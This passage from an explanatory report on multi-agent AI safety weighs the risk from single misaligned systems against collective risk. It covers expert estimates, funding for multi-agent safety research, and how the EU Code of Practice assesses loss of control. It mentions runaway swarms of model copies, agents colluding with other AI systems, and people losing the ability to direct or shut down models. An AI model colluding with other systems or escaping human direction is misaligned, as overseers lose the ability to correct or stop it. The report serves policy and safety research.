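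Vanessa Kosoy distinguished aligning one AI with one user from aligning all AI systems, collectively, with society as a whole. She said that people choosing which to work on would need to judge how fast each would progress without them, how hard each is, whether progress on one requires progress on the other, and how bad it would be if AI served only a small, powerful minority. She wasn't convinced that society-wide alignment should be the main focus, and asked for more detailed arguments.

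Work on society-wide alignment may have to start now, even if it depends on aligning single systems. Suppose researchers need five years to align AI reliably, and countries need ten years to negotiate a treaty on its use. The treaty would arrive in year 15 if the diplomats waited for the researchers, but it could be ready in year 10 if both groups started now and the diplomats could do most of their work before knowing exactly what aligned AI will look like.

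Some of that work needs no new AI research. Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment company, pointed out that such companies already have to document how they develop and test a product. Regulators can audit those records and block the product's sale, and they could do the same for powerful AI systems. So the difficulty of lowering c may be more political than scientific.

### Which risk do experts think is larger?

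There seems to be no survey in which experts compare the two risks directly. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts, who thought dangerous capabilities and competition would be equally severe, but those categories are broader than the two risks compared here.

Critch wrote in a comment on his 2020 post that problems other than individual misaligned systems made up the largest part of his estimate of existential risk. Rohin Shah, in another comment, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at 10% if nobody concerned about the long-term future tried to prevent it. He was much more optimistic than Critch about society's ability to govern AI. Tom Davidson's view is closer to the second row of the model, since he thought misalignment was much more dangerous than gradual disempowerment.

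These are informed guesses by people who had already written about the subject, and Critch and Shah made theirs before companies deployed agents in large numbers. Koçak and colleagues found 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk in their podcast interviews, but did not report how many concerned single systems and how many groups. Sorting them that way might be hard, because speakers left about a third of their claims about causes unstated.

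If the two rows are equally likely, halving s would lower the total by 11.5 percentage points on average, and halving c would lower it by about 5. Halving c would then be the better use of effort only if it took less than about half as much effort as halving s. That is possible, because few people have worked on lowering c.

### Who pays for work on groups?

In June 2026 several organisations offered up to $10 million for research on multi-agent safety, according to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026). The other funders included Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, a British research agency. They asked for proposals in four areas:

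- **Test environments**, such as simulated markets in which researchers can compare safety methods.
- **The science of agent networks**, including how groups gain new abilities and why they become unstable.
- **Infrastructure**, especially stress tests of the systems that agents use to prove their identity, build a reputation and make binding promises.
- **Oversight**, or ways to monitor large groups already in use and limit the harm they do.

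The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* offers grants of up to $300,000 or between $300,000 and $1 million, for one to two years. It could pay for ten of the largest grants or 33 grants of $300,000. A single experiment with a large swarm, on the scale of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work, could use up much of the fund. Most grant holders will therefore have to study smaller groups or cheaper models, even though some groups change their behaviour as they grow.

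The funders' reasoning resembles Critch's argument about neglect. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* predicts that market forces will solve some multi-agent problems but not others. Most groups of agents still work for one organisation, which has a good reason to fix them if they fail. When agents belong to different organisations, each may leave prevention to the others. By this argument, outside funders should concentrate on groups with several owners.

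Some money for research on groups also comes from broader programmes. Leading AI developers and philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with more than $10 million for AI safety in general. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a grant to the University of Toronto for research on how punishments regulate groups of agents. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* on multi-agent security is open all year and describes projects that include doctoral research at Oxford.

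There seems to be no public count of the people who work on multi-agent safety. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 taxonomy had 44 authors, but many of them work mainly on other subjects. The grants above also leave out what AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind spend on their own experiments on groups, so total spending could be much higher.

### What do present rules assess?

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is the European Union's main guide to assessing catastrophic risks from AI. It is meant to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission describes the Code as voluntary, and the safety chapter applies only to the few companies that make the most advanced models.

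The Code's basic unit of assessment is a model. Companies that sign it agree to assess each covered model for four risks: help with weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down "a model". A runaway swarm of copies would probably count, since the copies are all the same model. The production web might not, because each company's model could still obey a shutdown order even if people depended on the companies too much to give one.

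The Code includes groups as a possible source of these risks. Under the Code, companies should consider whether a model tends to collude with other AI systems, come into conflict with them or fail to coordinate, which are the three failures in the Cooperative AI Foundation's taxonomy. Anka Reuel, who co-wrote the taxonomy, was also a vice-chair of one of the Code's working groups. The Code's examples of safety measures include ways to identify agents and monitor incidents among them, but companies can choose other measures.

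Companies could test groups under the existing text. Their tests have to match how they expect people to use a model, with similar tools and supporting software, so a company that plans to run a thousand copies together should arguably test them together. Companies also agree to run lighter tests at points they choose during a model's life, which they can define by the computing power the model uses or by what it has access to. A company could choose to run these tests whenever its staff connect more than, say, 100 copies to a shared message board.

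Networks of weaker models are harder for the Code to cover, because it counts a risk as systemic only if the risk is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. A patchwork AGI made of narrow agents might therefore fall outside the Code. The trap facing the ten firms might also fall outside it, if ordinary AI were good enough to make it profitable to hand over decisions.

It is also unclear how much the Code would have helped in July. Companies carry out its full assessment mainly before they put a model on the market, and OpenAI did not intend to release the research model behind most of the attack. The Code's lighter tests also apply during development, but they would have revealed the problem only if OpenAI had chosen to test connected agents.

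Other parts of the AI Act apply to AI systems, which usually combine a model with an interface and other software. The European Commission says agents are not a separate category under the Act, so the rules for models and systems apply to them, but it calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary at this stage". The strictest duties apply to systems in high-risk uses, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Even when those duties apply, two companies' systems could each meet them and still fail together, like the drivers who had learned different rules about ambulances.

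Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both began in 2023 with thresholds for what a single model could do, such as help someone make a biological weapon. Both companies have since signed the Code, which requires them to define levels of risk in terms of a model's capabilities. The Code also allows other measures, so either company could add a threshold for what a group of agents can do.

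The companies that signed the White House accord could act sooner. They plan to agree on minimum standards, which could require a company to run new tests before it uses a group of agents that is larger, or freer to communicate, than any it has already tested.
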